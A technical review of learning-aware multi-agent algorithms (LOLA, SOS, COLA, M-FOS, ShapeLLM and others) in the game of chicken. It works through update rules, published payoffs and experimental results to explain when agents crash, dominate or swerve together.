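Two LOLA agents can crash because each updates as if the other were a naive learner about to yield. Whether they crash depends on how the rule calculates the effect of the opponent's next step. In most published tests, LOLA crashed when it used a linear approximation of that effect, but not when it used the exact payoff. The best-known crash, reported by Lu and colleagues (2022), doesn't clearly fit this pattern. The worked examples below are calculated from the update rules and published payoffs, and the experimental results come from the papers named.

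### Each agent waits for the other to yield

In Lu and colleagues' game, two LOLA agents crashed in about 86% of play and averaged −85.96 points each. Either agent could have limited its loss to 1 point a round by always swerving.

An example with Hutter's payoffs shows the cause. Suppose two agents each swerve with probability 0.20 and use LOLA with all three parts and a look-ahead rate of 0.01. The naive part of the gradient is 22, which favours swerving because the opponent usually goes straight. But each agent calculates that a naive opponent would raise its swerving probability to 0.42. Anticipating this step subtracts 8.8 and shaping it subtracts another 24.8, so the total gradient is −11.6. With a learning rate of 0.01, both agents' swerving probabilities therefore fall to about 0.08, although each agent predicted that the other's would rise to 0.42.

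The rule never compares the predicted step with the one the opponent took, so the agents repeat the mistake. Once both always go straight, the gradient is 30 − 4000λ, where λ is the look-ahead rate. Naive learners, for which λ is zero, would start swerving again immediately. LOLA agents with a rate above 0.0075 would keep crashing. In terms of the payoffs, this threshold is

(S − P) / ((greed − fear)(T + S − 2P)).

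If P is −300 rather than −30, the threshold falls from 0.0075 to about 0.0015. A worse crash therefore makes it easier for two LOLA agents to get stuck crashing.

*The Danger Of Arrogance* (Levi, Lu and colleagues, 2024) explains the crash in terms of Stackelberg strategies. A player using such a strategy chooses the policy that would earn it the most if its opponent saw the choice and made the best reply. In chicken this means going straight, since the best reply is to swerve. If both players do this, they crash. The paper calls a game non-coincidental if the pair of Stackelberg strategies is not a Nash equilibrium, and gives chicken as an example.

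They also show that LOLA and several related rules approximate a Stackelberg strategy by replacing the opponent's best reply with one or more learning steps. This helps explain why the same rules can do well in the prisoner's dilemma. When Levi and colleagues restricted players to policies between always defecting and tit-for-tat, the Stackelberg strategies formed the equilibrium that was best for both players. But the theory applies equally to exact and approximate LOLA, so it can't explain why one crashes and the other usually doesn't.

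### Outcomes at different look-ahead rates

Hutter (2020, revised 2021) paired agents that used the same rule and the same look-ahead rate. He tried seven rates from 0.1 to 100 while keeping the actual learning rate at 1, and ran 100 pairs for 1,000 updates at each rate.

At the lowest rates, one agent always went straight and the other always swerved, as with naive learners. With exact LOLA, mutual swerving became the most likely outcome at some intermediate rates, mainly below 1, as his average scores suggest. Assuming every run ended in one of the four pure outcomes, both agents swerved in about a quarter of runs at a rate of 1, a sixth at 3 and almost none at 10. In his prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation was most reliable at a rate of about 3, so a rate that suits one game may not suit the other.

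Pairs using exact SOS (stable opponent shaping), the variant that limits the shaping part of the update, did no better than naive learners at any of the rates tested. The two agents in a pair were equally likely to dominate.

Hutter got very different results with the approximate formulas originally proposed for LOLA and SOS. Pairs of LOLA agents and pairs of SOS agents both crashed at high look-ahead rates.

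In the iterated version of his experiment, Hutter used average payoffs per round to keep the gradients on a comparable scale. Over a wide range of look-ahead rates, both agents swerved more often than in the single-round game.

Memory may help because a player that remembers its own last move can play win-stay, lose-shift, which Hutter's predicting agents can't. Hutter doesn't report which policies his agents learned, so it isn't clear whether they used it. He also doesn't report whether memory prevents crashes under the approximate formulas.

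### Why a straight-line approximation leads to crashes

The approximate version, often called Taylor LOLA after the Taylor series, assumes that the agent's payoff keeps changing at its present rate however far the opponent's parameters move. This assumption fails for large moves in these experiments because they use a sigmoid to turn each parameter into a probability, and a sigmoid flattens out near 0 and 1. It would hold if the parameters were the swerving probabilities themselves, since a player's average payoff is a linear function of its opponent's probability.

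With the payoffs of Lu and colleagues, each agent averages −25 when both swerve half the time and use a look-ahead rate of 1. A naive opponent's next step would add 12.25 to its sigmoid input and make it swerve almost always, which would raise the agent's average to 0.5. The straight-line approximation instead gives a gain of 156 points, for an average of 131, although no player can get more than 1 in this game.

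The approximation also treats any further push on the opponent as equally valuable, so Taylor LOLA with all three parts subtracts about 144 from the agent's sigmoid input in a single update. Exact LOLA accounts for the fact that the opponent will almost always swerve anyway, so going straight more often gains little beyond the 1 point of greed. It subtracts only 0.25, which lowers the agent's probability of swerving from 0.50 to 0.44.

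If both agents make the Taylor update, each ends up with a near-zero probability of swerving. The sigmoid is almost flat there, so even a crash penalty of 100 barely changes their policies afterwards. The opposite probably happened to the naive learners in the same game, whose large first update may have left them both stuck swerving.

### Why SOS fails to prevent the crash

Letcher and colleagues designed SOS in 2018 to prevent what they called arrogant behaviour, by which they meant a mistake in LOLA's predictions. They demonstrated it in the tandem game, where two agents choose numbers x and y. The first agent's payoff is 2x − (x + y)² and the second's is 2y − (x + y)². Naive learners settle where x + y = 1, and their payoffs add up to 0. LOLA agents each choose a higher number because they expect the other to choose a lower one. With a look-ahead rate of 0.1, they settle where x + y is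 about 1.31, and their payoffs add up to −0.82.

SOS multiplies the shaping part by a factor between 0 and 1, which it recalculates at every update. The factor has to meet two conditions:

- The full gradient must never point away from the LookAhead gradient, which is the naive part plus anticipation.
- The shaping part must fade out as the naive gradient approaches zero, so that SOS agents stay at resting points where naive learners would stay.

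In the tandem game this is enough to bring two SOS agents to x + y = 1. But in chicken the LookAhead gradient can be wrong. If both players always go straight, the naive gradient towards swerving is 30 with Hutter's payoffs, but the LookAhead gradient is 30 − 1200λ, which is negative when λ exceeds 0.025. At λ = 0.025 the agent predicts that its opponent will go from never swerving to swerving 75% of the time, and above 75% going straight is the better action. The shaping term also favours going straight, so it points the same way as the LookAhead gradient and SOS leaves the shaping term at full strength.

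At rates between 0.0075 and 0.025, the first condition works in this simplified case. The LookAhead gradient still points towards swerving, so SOS limits the shaping part and the agents stop crashing, whereas LOLA agents would still crash. The second condition doesn't help at higher rates because a crash isn't a fixed point for naive learners. Hutter points out that to rule out this error, SOS would have to compare its gradient with the naive gradient instead of the LookAhead gradient.

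### Agents that predict each other correctly

If the crash comes from a false assumption about the opponent, a natural remedy is to correct it. Higher-order LOLA is meant to do this in stages. Order 0 is a naive learner, order 1 is LOLA, order 2 assumes that its opponent uses LOLA, and so on. The table shows what each order does in the earlier example, where both agents swerve 20% of the time and the look-ahead and learning rates are 0.01.

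| Order | Assumed opponent | Change in swerving probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Doesn't learn | +0.220 |
| 1 | Naive learner | −0.116 |
| 2 | Order 1 | +0.018 |
| 3 | Order 2 | −0.115 |
| 4 | Order 3 | −0.061 |
| Limit | Same rule as the agent | −0.103 |

An order-2 agent correctly predicts that a LOLA opponent will go straight more often, so it swerves slightly more. An order-3 agent predicts this concession and exploits it. The changes settle at −0.103, where each agent's prediction of the other is correct.

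Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, call a pair of update rules consistent if they have this property. If f and g are the changes that two agents A and B make to their swerving probabilities p and q, then A's rule must satisfy

f(p, q) = λ · ∂/∂p U(p, q + g(p, q)),

where U is A's average payoff, and B's rule must satisfy the corresponding equation. Willi and colleagues proved that higher-order LOLA is consistent in the limit if it converges, subject to some technical conditions.

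But the consistent agents in the table still go straight more often. Their predictions are correct, but each can still influence the other. If A's swerving probability were 1 percentage point higher, B's next change would be about 0.59 points lower, so A still has a reason to put pressure on B. Willi and colleagues similarly used the tandem game to prove that consistent agents can move away from the resting points of naive learners. Researchers had previously suspected that inconsistency caused LOLA's arrogant behaviour.

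Higher-order LOLA may also fail to converge. In the tandem game, with a look-ahead rate of 1 and both numbers at 0, successive orders would change each number by 2, 6, 14 and 30, and so on in growing amounts. In the chicken example, it fails to converge when the look-ahead rate is above about 0.018.

A consistent rule can still exist at higher rates, but it may behave differently. At a rate of 0.1, the equations for Hutter's game have a solution in which both agents end up swerving 86% of the time and average about 26.5, compared with 22.5 in the mixed equilibrium. In that solution, swerving more makes the opponent swerve slightly more too, so going straight no longer pushes the opponent to yield.

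COLA (consistent LOLA) looks for consistent rules without working through the orders one by one. It trains one neural network for each agent, which takes both agents' policies as input and outputs that agent's next update. Training reduces the consistency loss, a measure of how far the two sides of the equations differ, over many randomly chosen pairs of policies. The trained networks then update a pair of agents in the game. As the Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* notes, COLA and higher-order LOLA still look only one learning step ahead.

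Competitive gradient descent (CGD), which Schäfer and Anandkumar proposed in 2019, approximates the game around the players' current policies and finds a pair of steps that form a Nash equilibrium of the approximation. They claimed that a series of successively better approximations to CGD would reproduce higher-order LOLA. Willi and colleagues proved that the series instead reproduces higher-order LookAhead, which anticipates the opponent's step without shaping it. CGD is therefore not consistent in Willi and colleagues' sense.

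It does avoid the mistake that leads to crashes, though. If both agents swerve with probability p in Hutter's game, the three rules without shaping change that probability as follows:

- naive learning: λ(30 − 40p);
- LookAhead: λ(30 − 40p)(1 − 40λ);
- CGD: λ(30 − 40p)/(1 + 40λ).

LookAhead reverses the naive step when the look-ahead rate λ exceeds 0.025, because each agent accounts for its opponent's reaction but not for the opponent also looking ahead. CGD accounts for both and shrinks the step without reversing it, so two agents that always go straight will begin to swerve at any look-ahead rate. At a rate of 0.1, CGD also closes any gap between the agents' probabilities of swerving and brings both to the mixed equilibrium.

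### COLA's chicken experiment

Willi and colleagues tested these rules in chicken with the payoffs that Lu and colleagues used, including −100 for a crash. Their plots show each rule's updates as arrows on a plane, so each agent apparently had a single parameter and no memory of earlier rounds. The look-ahead rates seem to have been 0.04 and 0.5, although the caption that gives them names a different game.

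They reported that Taylor LOLA and SOS crashed at high look-ahead rates, while COLA, higher-order LOLA, CGD and exact LOLA swerved. Chicken was the only game they tested in which exact and Taylor LOLA behaved differently.

The size of the first update fits this result. If both agents start with a 0.5 probability of swerving and the rate is 0.04, exact and Taylor LOLA each add about 0.25 to an agent's sigmoid input, making it more likely to swerve. At a rate of 0.5, exact LOLA subtracts about 0.3, while Taylor LOLA subtracts about 33, which leaves both agents stuck going straight.

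The consistency losses were as follows:

| Look-ahead rate | LOLA | Order 4 | CGD | COLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0009 | 0.000000006 | 0.04 | 0.0005 |
| 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 1.31 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 11.99 | 73.28 | 8.46 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 643 | 4,320 | 2,330 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 2,429 | 46,637 | 1,677 | 0.01 |

COLA had by far the lowest consistency loss at high rates, but consistency doesn't explain which agents crashed. At a rate of 0.5, fourth-order LOLA and CGD predicted their opponents' updates very badly, yet Willi and colleagues reported that both swerved. They found it interesting that higher-order LOLA swerved reliably even though its updates looked chaotic.

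"Swerved" is also ambiguous here, because an average of 0 fits both domination and mutual swerving. Willi and colleagues describe swerving as the better outcome for both agents but don't report how often each of the four outcomes occurred. CGD might have reached the mixed equilibrium, where the average is also close to 0. Exact LOLA might have ended in domination in some or all runs, because its first update from an even start makes both agents go straight slightly more often. The experiment is good evidence that these rules avoid a crash but weaker evidence that they lead to mutual swerving.

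A rule that does well in chicken may do badly in other games. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, CGD ended in mutual defection even at a high look-ahead rate. Taylor LOLA and SOS learned tit-for-tat there, although they crashed in chicken. COLA learned a noisier version of tit-for-tat, with close to the best total payoff. Exact LOLA did well in both games, learning tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma and avoiding crashes in chicken.

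### Can the two LOLA results be reconciled?

Willi and colleagues (2022) and Lu and colleagues (2022), two papers with some of the same authors, seem at first to contradict each other. Exact LOLA avoided crashing in one, while LOLA crashed 86% of the time in the other. In a later tournament by Cooijmans and colleagues (2023), two LOLA agents with memory-one policies had an average payoff of −1.64 ± 0.37 each, which implies that they crashed in only about 1.6% of play.

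| Experiment | Formula | Policy | LOLA against LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Exact, as printed | Unclear whether it has memory | Crashed in 86% of play |
| Willi and colleagues | Taylor | Apparently a single probability | Crashed at high rates |
| Willi and colleagues | Exact | Apparently a single probability | Avoided crashing |
| Hutter, single round | Taylor | Predicts the opponent | Crashed at high rates |
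| Hutter, single round | Exact | Predicts the opponent | Swerved together or one dominated |
| Hutter, iterated | Exact | Memory-one | Swerved together more often |
| Cooijmans and colleagues | Exact, as described | Memory-one | Crashed in 1.6% of play |

The two 2022 papers use identical payoffs, so the payoffs can't explain the conflict between them. The look-ahead rate is also an unlikely explanation. Lu and colleagues used a learning rate of 1 and apparently a look-ahead rate of 1, while the higher look-ahead rate in the other paper was 0.5, but exact LOLA's first update from an even start is small in both cases.

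Lu and colleagues don't specify whether their chicken policies respond to the previous round, so memory could have contributed to the crashes. But agents with memory rarely crashed in the tournament, and Hutter's agents swerved together more often when they had it. If memory caused the crashes, it must have worked differently than in those two experiments.

The most likely explanation is that Lu and colleagues used a Taylor version of LOLA in their code, though their paper prints the exact formula. Taylor LOLA agents would usually go straight after a single update, as theirs did, whereas an exact LOLA update to a single swerving probability would only lower it from 0.50 to 0.44.

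Continuing the exact calculation supports the same conclusion. If two exact LOLA agents start with swerving probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 and use a rate of 1, they both go straight more and more often at first. After about 16 updates, the second agent yields and the first dominates it from then on. Over 100 updates, they crash only about 12% of the time. Starting probabilities that were closer together would prolong the crashes, but random ones are seldom close enough to produce an average crash rate of 86%.

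This is an inference, and confirming it would require running the original code with both formulas. The low crash rate in the tournament doesn't confirm it, because the smaller learning steps used there may have prevented crashes as much as the exact formula did.

The 2023 tournament appears to be the latest test of LOLA against itself in chicken. Garcia Segura and colleagues' 2025 experiments include chicken, but their language-model agents use a shaping method that doesn't need LOLA's second derivatives, so the results don't resolve the disagreement.

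## What changes when an agent learns to steer its opponent over many updates?

A LOLA agent considers only its opponent's next update. An agent that counts its payoff over many of its opponent's updates may accept a series of crashes now to dominate later. In the published tests on chicken, agents that learned this way nearly always ended up going straight while a naive learner swerved. They did worse against a LOLA opponent that had already started going straight, so committing first can matter more in chicken than planning further ahead. The worked examples and shares of play below are derived from the update rules, payoffs and published scores.

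### Crashing now to dominate later

Suppose a naive learner with Hutter's payoffs and a learning rate of 0.005 starts out always going straight. If its opponent always swerves, the opponent gets 0 in every episode (the play between one update and the next), and the learner keeps going straight. But if the opponent always goes straight too, the learner would score 30 more by swerving, so each update raises its probability of swerving by 0.15.

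| Episode | Learner's swerving probability | Stubborn agent's payoff | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −30 | −30 |
| 2 | 0.15 | −19.5 | −49.5 |
| 3 | 0.30 | −9 | −58.5 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 1.5 | −57 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 12 | −45 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 22.5 | −22.5 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 33 | 10.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 40 | 50.5 |

The stubborn agent does worse than a yielding one for the first six episodes and better after that. Over 100 episodes, the stubborn agent averages about 37. A LOLA agent that assumed a single learning step of the correct size by its opponent would consider only the improvement from −30 to −19.5. If it initially swerved at least 75% of the time, it would yield to this learner permanently.

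An agent can't afford to crash indefinitely, however. If it crashes for a share k of the episodes and dominates in the rest, it averages kP + (1 − k)T. This beats yielding throughout only if

k < (T − S)/(T − P).

The limit is 57% of episodes with Hutter's payoffs and 25% with those of Garcia Segura and colleagues, but just under 2% with those of Lu and colleagues, where the penalty for a crash is 100. It doesn't depend on R, or therefore on greed as measured by T − R, because once one player has to yield, the stake is the difference in payoff between dominating and being dominated.

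### M-FOS: a game whose moves are policies

Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), which Lu and colleagues introduced in 2022, treats the whole course of learning as a larger game, the meta-game. Each step of the meta-game is a full episode of chicken. After each episode, the opponent updates its policy in its usual way, while a neural network takes both players' latest policies as input and outputs the policy that M-FOS will use next. The payoff for the step is the reward M-FOS receives in the episode.

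If p_t and q_t are the two players' policies in episode t, training looks for the network that maximises the expected value of

U(p₀, q₀) + U(p₁, q₁) + … + U(p_T, q_T), where T = 100.

In this sum, the opponent's policy changes between episodes according to q_{t+1} = f(p_t, q_t), where f is the opponent's update rule, so M-FOS's choice in one episode affects what it faces in all later ones. LOLA differentiates f, so f must be known. M-FOS treats f as part of its environment and learns by trial and error which sequences of policies earn high rewards, which is why the method is called model-free.

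M-FOS can also make larger policy changes between episodes than a gradient learner, which can only adjust its current policy. For example, M-FOS can switch from always swerving in one episode to always going straight in the next.

M-FOS doesn't need the opponent's payoffs or learning rule, but in the payoff-table games it does see the opponent's policy, which gives it more information than a record of moves would. It also needs a great deal of practice against the kind of opponent it will meet. Lu and colleagues trained the network either with PPO, using 4,096 runs in each batch, or with a genetic algorithm, which tries many randomly altered networks and keeps the best. They reported the better result for each pairing, but M-FOS's own chicken scores differed by no more than 0.01 between the two methods, so this choice barely affected those scores.

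### M-MAML: choosing only the starting policy

Lu and colleagues built M-MAML as a baseline that also plans over 100 updates but can't keep steering its opponent. It is a multi-agent version of a method for finding starting parameters from which a learner adapts well. Its training maximises the same sum of payoffs but optimises only the first policy. After that, the agent updates as a naive learner, and the training assumes that its opponent does too.

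Against a naive learner, M-MAML averaged 0.27 and M-FOS averaged 0.97. That gap may exaggerate how much continued steering is worth, because M-MAML apparently didn't find the strongest opening. Suppose each policy is a single probability of swerving, computed by a sigmoid. A player that starts deep in the flat part of the sigmoid, where it almost always goes straight, will hardly change afterwards. A naive learner with a random starting policy would crash into it in about half of the first episode and then swerve in the other 99 episodes. The first player would average about 0.5, well above M-MAML's 0.27, without making any decisions after choosing its starting policy.

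Two M-MAML agents averaged −0.15 each, which means that they crashed in about 0.15% of play.

### The chicken scores

Here are M-FOS's results in chicken. The last column gives the share of play that ended in a crash.

| M-FOS's opponent | M-FOS | Opponent | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | 0.97 | −1.03 | 0.03% |
| M-MAML | 0.86 | −1.08 | 0.11% |
| LOLA | −0.94 | 0.87 | 0.04% |
| LOLA, with M-FOS choosing its first policy | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5% |
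| Another M-FOS agent | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.01% |

Both the naive learner and M-MAML finished below −1, the payoff a player can guarantee itself by always swerving. They fell short because they crashed before they learned to yield.

Against a naive learner, M-FOS gains surprisingly little from its long horizon. LOLA already averaged 0.94 against the same opponent, and no player can get more than 1. The other two games that Lu and colleagues tested left much more room for improvement:

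| Game | LOLA against a naive learner | M-FOS against a naive learner | Highest payoff in the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | −1.30 | −0.51 | 0 |
| Matching pennies | 0.02 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Chicken | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies, M-FOS has to keep changing its policy to exploit its opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma, it first plays tit-for-tat until the naive learner is cooperating enough, then alternates between a policy that rewards cooperation only part of the time and one that defects. The naive learner never settles, and it averages −2.14, which is worse than the −2 of mutual defection. In chicken, once the naive learner always swerves, M-FOS only has to keep going straight. The naive learner keeps swerving because that is its best reply.

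Lu and colleagues also tested M-FOS in the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that sees M-FOS's next policy and computes a near-perfect reply. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, using a policy close to what William Press and Freeman Dyson called zero-determinant extortion in 2012. Such a policy enforces a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs that favours the extortioner, while keeping cooperation the other player's best reply. It has to respond to the opponent's moves, because a player who always defects gives its opponent no reason to cooperate. In chicken, the equivalent is the much cruder policy of always going straight, which makes swerving the best reply and holds the other player to S.

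### Why the first policy decided the contest with LOLA

LOLA was the only opponent to beat M-FOS in chicken, and it dominated at least 90% of play. In the standard set-up, both agents start with random policies, and LOLA usually goes straight after its first update. So by the time M-FOS chooses its own policy, LOLA has usually already committed to going straight.

M-FOS could also go straight and wait for LOLA to give way. But with a crash penalty of 100, crashing throughout just two of 100 episodes would leave M-FOS worse off than always yielding, even if LOLA gave way in all the others, and LOLA may hold out far longer than that. In the earlier example with sigmoid policies, LOLA's first update subtracted about 67 from the input that sets its swerving probability. The sigmoid's slope at that point is about 10⁻²⁹, so even crashing in every round would not noticeably change LOLA's policy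 within 100 updates. If something like this happened in the experiment, M-FOS's best option was to yield, for a score of about −1. Its actual score of −0.94 was probably close to the best it could get.

Lu and colleagues then let M-FOS learn its first policy too, and the result reversed, to 0.5 for M-FOS and −1.5 for LOLA. An early commitment works especially well against LOLA because of LOLA's opponent shaping. If the opponent's sigmoid is already flat, LOLA predicts practically no push towards swerving, and the shaping part of its gradient disappears. The remaining naive part strongly favours swerving against a player that always goes straight. From a starting probability of 0.5, one such update adds about 25 to LOLA's sigmoid input, and LOLA then almost always swerves.

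The published scores fit this account closely. Suppose M-FOS goes straight from the start and LOLA's random first policy swerves half the time on average. In the first episode, M-FOS gets −49.5 and LOLA gets −50.5. If LOLA then yields for the remaining 99 episodes, M-FOS averages 0.495 and LOLA averages −1.495. This comparison assumes that the published averages for this pairing include the first episode, which the standard averages seem to leave out. Two random policies would crash about a quarter of the time in their first episode, and this alone would lower both scores by 0.25.

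If this is what happened, M-FOS made little use of its ability to steer its opponent. A program that always went straight and never learned would also have scored 0.495 against LOLA. M-FOS mainly had to work out which policy to start with.

M-MAML chose its first policy but still lost heavily to M-FOS, which started from a random one. M-MAML learns naively after its first policy, so an opponent that keeps going straight can push it back towards swerving unless that policy is very extreme. M-FOS did this with crashes that added up to only about a tenth of one episode. A first policy works as a commitment only if the player's own learning rule won't undo it in the time available.

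### How M-FOS agents train against each other

When two M-FOS agents train against each other, each treats the other as part of its environment, which avoids a regress of agents modelling agents that model them. But Lu and colleagues point out that the two are then independent learners in the meta-game, so training may be unstable and the result can depend heavily on how they start. Naive learners face the same difficulty in the original game.

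Their remedy is a training schedule in which an M-FOS agent at first plays only naive learners. Other M-FOS agents then gradually replace the naive learners, slowly enough that each agent should always be playing almost as well as possible against the current mix of opponents. The idea comes partly from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's tracing procedure, a method of choosing among equilibria. In that procedure, players begin with a shared expectation of how the others will behave and adjust from there.

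In chicken, this schedule starts the agents off as dominators, because going straight scores best against naive learners. Suppose every naive opponent swerves and every M-FOS opponent goes straight. Compared with swerving, going straight gains 1 against a naive learner and loses 99 against another M-FOS agent, so it is better only if more than 99% of opponents are naive. M-FOS agents therefore need some way to avoid going straight together almost as soon as they begin to meet each other.

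The two M-FOS agents' final score of −0.01 each shows that they learned to avoid crashing, but it is consistent with either mutual swerving or one agent dominating the other. Each agent sees both players' previous policies, and the first pair is random, which gives them a shared signal that learning agents usually lack. They could learn, for instance, that whichever agent happened to start out more aggressive goes straight from then on while the other swerves.

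Lu and colleagues plotted 32 final policies from M-FOS agents playing each other in the prisoner's dilemma, and most were close to tit-for-tat. They give no such plot for chicken. The Cooperative AI Foundation article describes M-FOS as achieving "perfect cooperation in self-play", but the evidence for this is stronger in the prisoner's dilemma than in chicken. The same article lists as an open question whether two M-FOS agents can also converge on bad equilibria.

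### ShapeLLM: steering with a language model

M-FOS outputs a complete policy before every episode. This is easy when a policy consists of a few probabilities, but not when it is a language model with two billion parameters. Garcia Segura and colleagues therefore developed ShapeLLM for their 2025 experiments. In ShapeLLM, the shaper is a language model that chooses one move at a time. It influences its opponent only through those moves and doesn't see the opponent's parameters.

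A shaper needs memory of what has just happened, so that it can reward or punish a move, and of how the opponent's behaviour has been changing from one game to the next, so that it can steer the opponent's learning. ShapeLLM puts both into the prompt as text. The prompt gives the number of times each of the four outcomes has occurred so far, followed by the outcome of the previous round. The counts carry over from game to game and, unlike a full list of moves, take up no more space as the games go on.

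The timing of the updates is also essential. Training consists of trials, each with five games of 20 rounds. The naive learner updates after every game to increase its payoff in that game. The shaper updates only at the end of the trial, to increase its total over all five games. A move that loses the shaper points in the first game can therefore still increase its total if it makes the opponent easier to exploit in the fourth. According to Garcia Segura and colleagues, training lasted 200 to 300 trials, so each naive learner updated 1,000 to 1,500 times.

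With T at 3 and S at 1, two naive learners split the one-sided outcomes between them and averaged 2 each. With a shaper, the outcome was the same in every run, and the shaper averaged 2.98 to its opponent's 1.01. Given these averages, the shaper must have dominated at least 98% of rounds, with almost no crashes. The result barely changed when Garcia Segura and colleagues lengthened the test games to 50 or 100 rounds.

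These scores aren't quite comparable with those of M-FOS. An M-FOS score averages over all 100 updates, so it includes what the agent lost while it was changing its opponent's behavior. The ShapeLLM scores come from games after training, when the opponent had already learned to swerve, so they leave out what the shaper lost during training.

As with M-FOS, steering takes a simpler form in chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma. The prisoner's dilemma shaper cut its cooperation sharply, held it steady for a while to keep the opponent cooperating, and then slowly lowered it further. The chicken shaper stopped swerving early in training and left its opponent to adapt. The chicken result would probably also last longer, because the exploited player was already making its best reply. The exploited player in the prisoner's dilemma averaged 0.10 when it could have earned at least 1 by always defecting,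 so it could still learn to do better.

### Does the result depend on how the opponent starts?

Garcia Segura and colleagues created different opponents by changing the letters that stand for the two actions, because the choice of letters strongly affects how often an untrained model swerves. They tried all 325 pairs of capital letters and picked the three with swerving probabilities closest to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The actual probabilities, averaged over the five prompts a naive learner can see, were 0.80, 0.50 and 0.26. The table also includes two tests with reworded prompts.

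| Test | Shaper | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Opponent starts at about 0.75 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Opponent starts at about 0.5 | 2.99 | 1.01 |
| Opponent starts at about 0.25 | 2.95 | 1.05 |
| Payoffs set out as a table | 2.99 | 1.01 |
| Actions listed in reverse order | 2.77 | 1.23 |

The shaper took longer to stop swerving against an aggressive opponent than against more accommodating ones, but the final outcome was much the same. These results test the training method rather than a single trained shaper, because Garcia Segura and colleagues trained a new shaper for each opponent. For the most aggressive one, they also lowered its learning rate by more than half.

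The lower score in the last row comes from one run in which the shaper failed to dominate. With the actions in reverse order, the untrained models both swerved in about 99% of rounds, which gave each a score of 2. They so rarely tried anything else that in some runs neither changed. Garcia Segura and colleagues added a bonus for varied moves, which faded out during training, and most shapers then learned to dominate. In one of the five runs, though, both players kept swerving, only because the shaper explored too little to discover that going straight scored higher. Four scores of 3 and one of 2 average 2.8, close to the 2.77 in the table.

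### Is it the extra information or the training?

A shaper sees more than its opponent does, and this information alone might explain its advantage. To test this, Garcia Segura and colleagues paired two naive learners and gave one of them a count of past outcomes that, unlike the shaper's, reset with each game.

The better-informed learner outscored its opponent only when it also started with an advantage. In that case, it was already going straight while its opponent swerved in 40% of rounds at the beginning of training. It got the better role in four runs out of five and averaged 2.60 to its opponent's 1.38. When the opponent's actions had different letters, the learner swerved while its opponent went straight in 46% of the opening rounds. It ended up yielding in every run and averaged 1.00 to its opponent's 3.00. A shaper that trained against an opponent with those same letters averaged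 2.99.

Extra information therefore isn't enough, and the starting policies decide the outcome between naive learners here, as they do in the simpler models. The shaper, however, won from a position in which a naive learner always lost, which is the paper's strongest evidence that shaping does something in chicken that ordinary learning doesn't.

The comparison leaves one other difference uncontrolled. In the main chicken experiment, the shaper's learning rate was a tenth of its opponent's and it updated a fifth as often, whereas the two naive learners in the check had the same learning rate and update schedule as each other. A player that changes slowly is hard to move off its strategy, so slow learning could itself act as a commitment. But this doesn't easily explain the result with the second set of letters, because a player that begins by yielding and learns slowly should keep yielding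 for longer, which gives its opponent more time to settle into going straight. Giving a naive learner the shaper's learning rate and update schedule would be a more direct test.

### Larger models and pairs of shapers

The October 2025 version of the study used only the small Gemma 2 model, which is tiny by current standards. Garcia Segura and colleagues reportedly added a second small model, Llama 3.2 with about one billion parameters, in the version for a 2026 conference, and shaping worked there too. Neither model says much about large ones. A more capable model might be a better shaper, but it might also notice that it is being steered. (The naive learners had no instruction to look for this and could see only one past round.)

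The agents also had to answer with a single letter, although language models can normally talk to each other. This meant an agent could threaten to go straight only by actually doing it. Talk could matter a great deal in chicken, since a player who convinces the other that it will go straight has in effect won. Players could also use it to propose taking turns.

In the chicken experiments, each shaper faced a naive learner, never another shaper. Two shapers that both stopped swerving early would crash repeatedly. Unlike LOLA agents, they would learn from the crashes, because they learn from the payoffs they receive and not from a prediction of what the opponent will do. But if both update at the end of each trial, each treats the other as a fixed part of its environment during the trial. They would then be naive learners that update less often, and one would probably end up dominating the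 other, depending on their starting policies.

In *Multi-Agent Cooperation Through Learning-Aware Policy Gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) proposed a later rule for agents that take each other's learning into account. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (February 2026) drops the separate timetables for shaper and learner. It trains sequence models, the family that includes language models, against varied opponents, and they learn to adapt within an episode without changing their parameters. This adaptability makes them open to extortion. When two such agents meet, each tries to steer how the other adapts, and this mutual pressure leads them to cooperate.

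Two extortioners in the prisoner's dilemma can raise each other's cooperation, because each has to cooperate some of the time to keep the other cooperating. This mechanism may not carry over to chicken, where neither has to cooperate to make the other swerve. If both adapt quickly, the first to swerve teaches the other to keep going straight.

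## Which changes to the game or to training bring about cooperation?

Learning agents can learn to swerve together if an outside party decides who moves first or adds rewards and penalties to the payoffs. Both approaches have worked in versions of chicken, but neither does much to protect participating agents from one that doesn't take part. A third approach leaves the game unchanged and trains agents against a mixture of opponents. This leads to cooperation in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, but the explanation for why it works there mostly fails in chicken. The worked figures below are calculated from the published payoffs and rules, and the experimental results come from the papers named.

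### A mediator that decides who leads

The player who dominates in chicken has in effect moved first and left the other to react. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025) builds this advantage into the rules. In each step of its game, one player leads by choosing an action, and the others respond in a fixed way. A mediator, itself a learning agent, picks the leader.

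Their version of chicken has three actions. If the leader goes straight, it gets 7 and the follower swerves for 2. If the leader swerves, the follower goes straight and the payoffs are reversed. If the leader brakes, the follower brakes too and each gets 6. Mutual braking therefore replaces mutual swerving, with T = 7, R = 6 and S = 2. The players cannot crash, because the follower never goes straight when the leader does.

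An episode lasts four steps. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi measure fairness by minimum welfare, the lowest total payoff any player receives. The table shows minimum welfare under three simple patterns of play, assuming that every follower in the four-player game gets the follower's payoff.

| Pattern of play | Two players | Four players |
|---|---|---|
| One player always leads and goes straight | 8 | 8 |
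| Players take turns leading and go straight | 18 | 13 |
| Every leader brakes | 24 | 24 |

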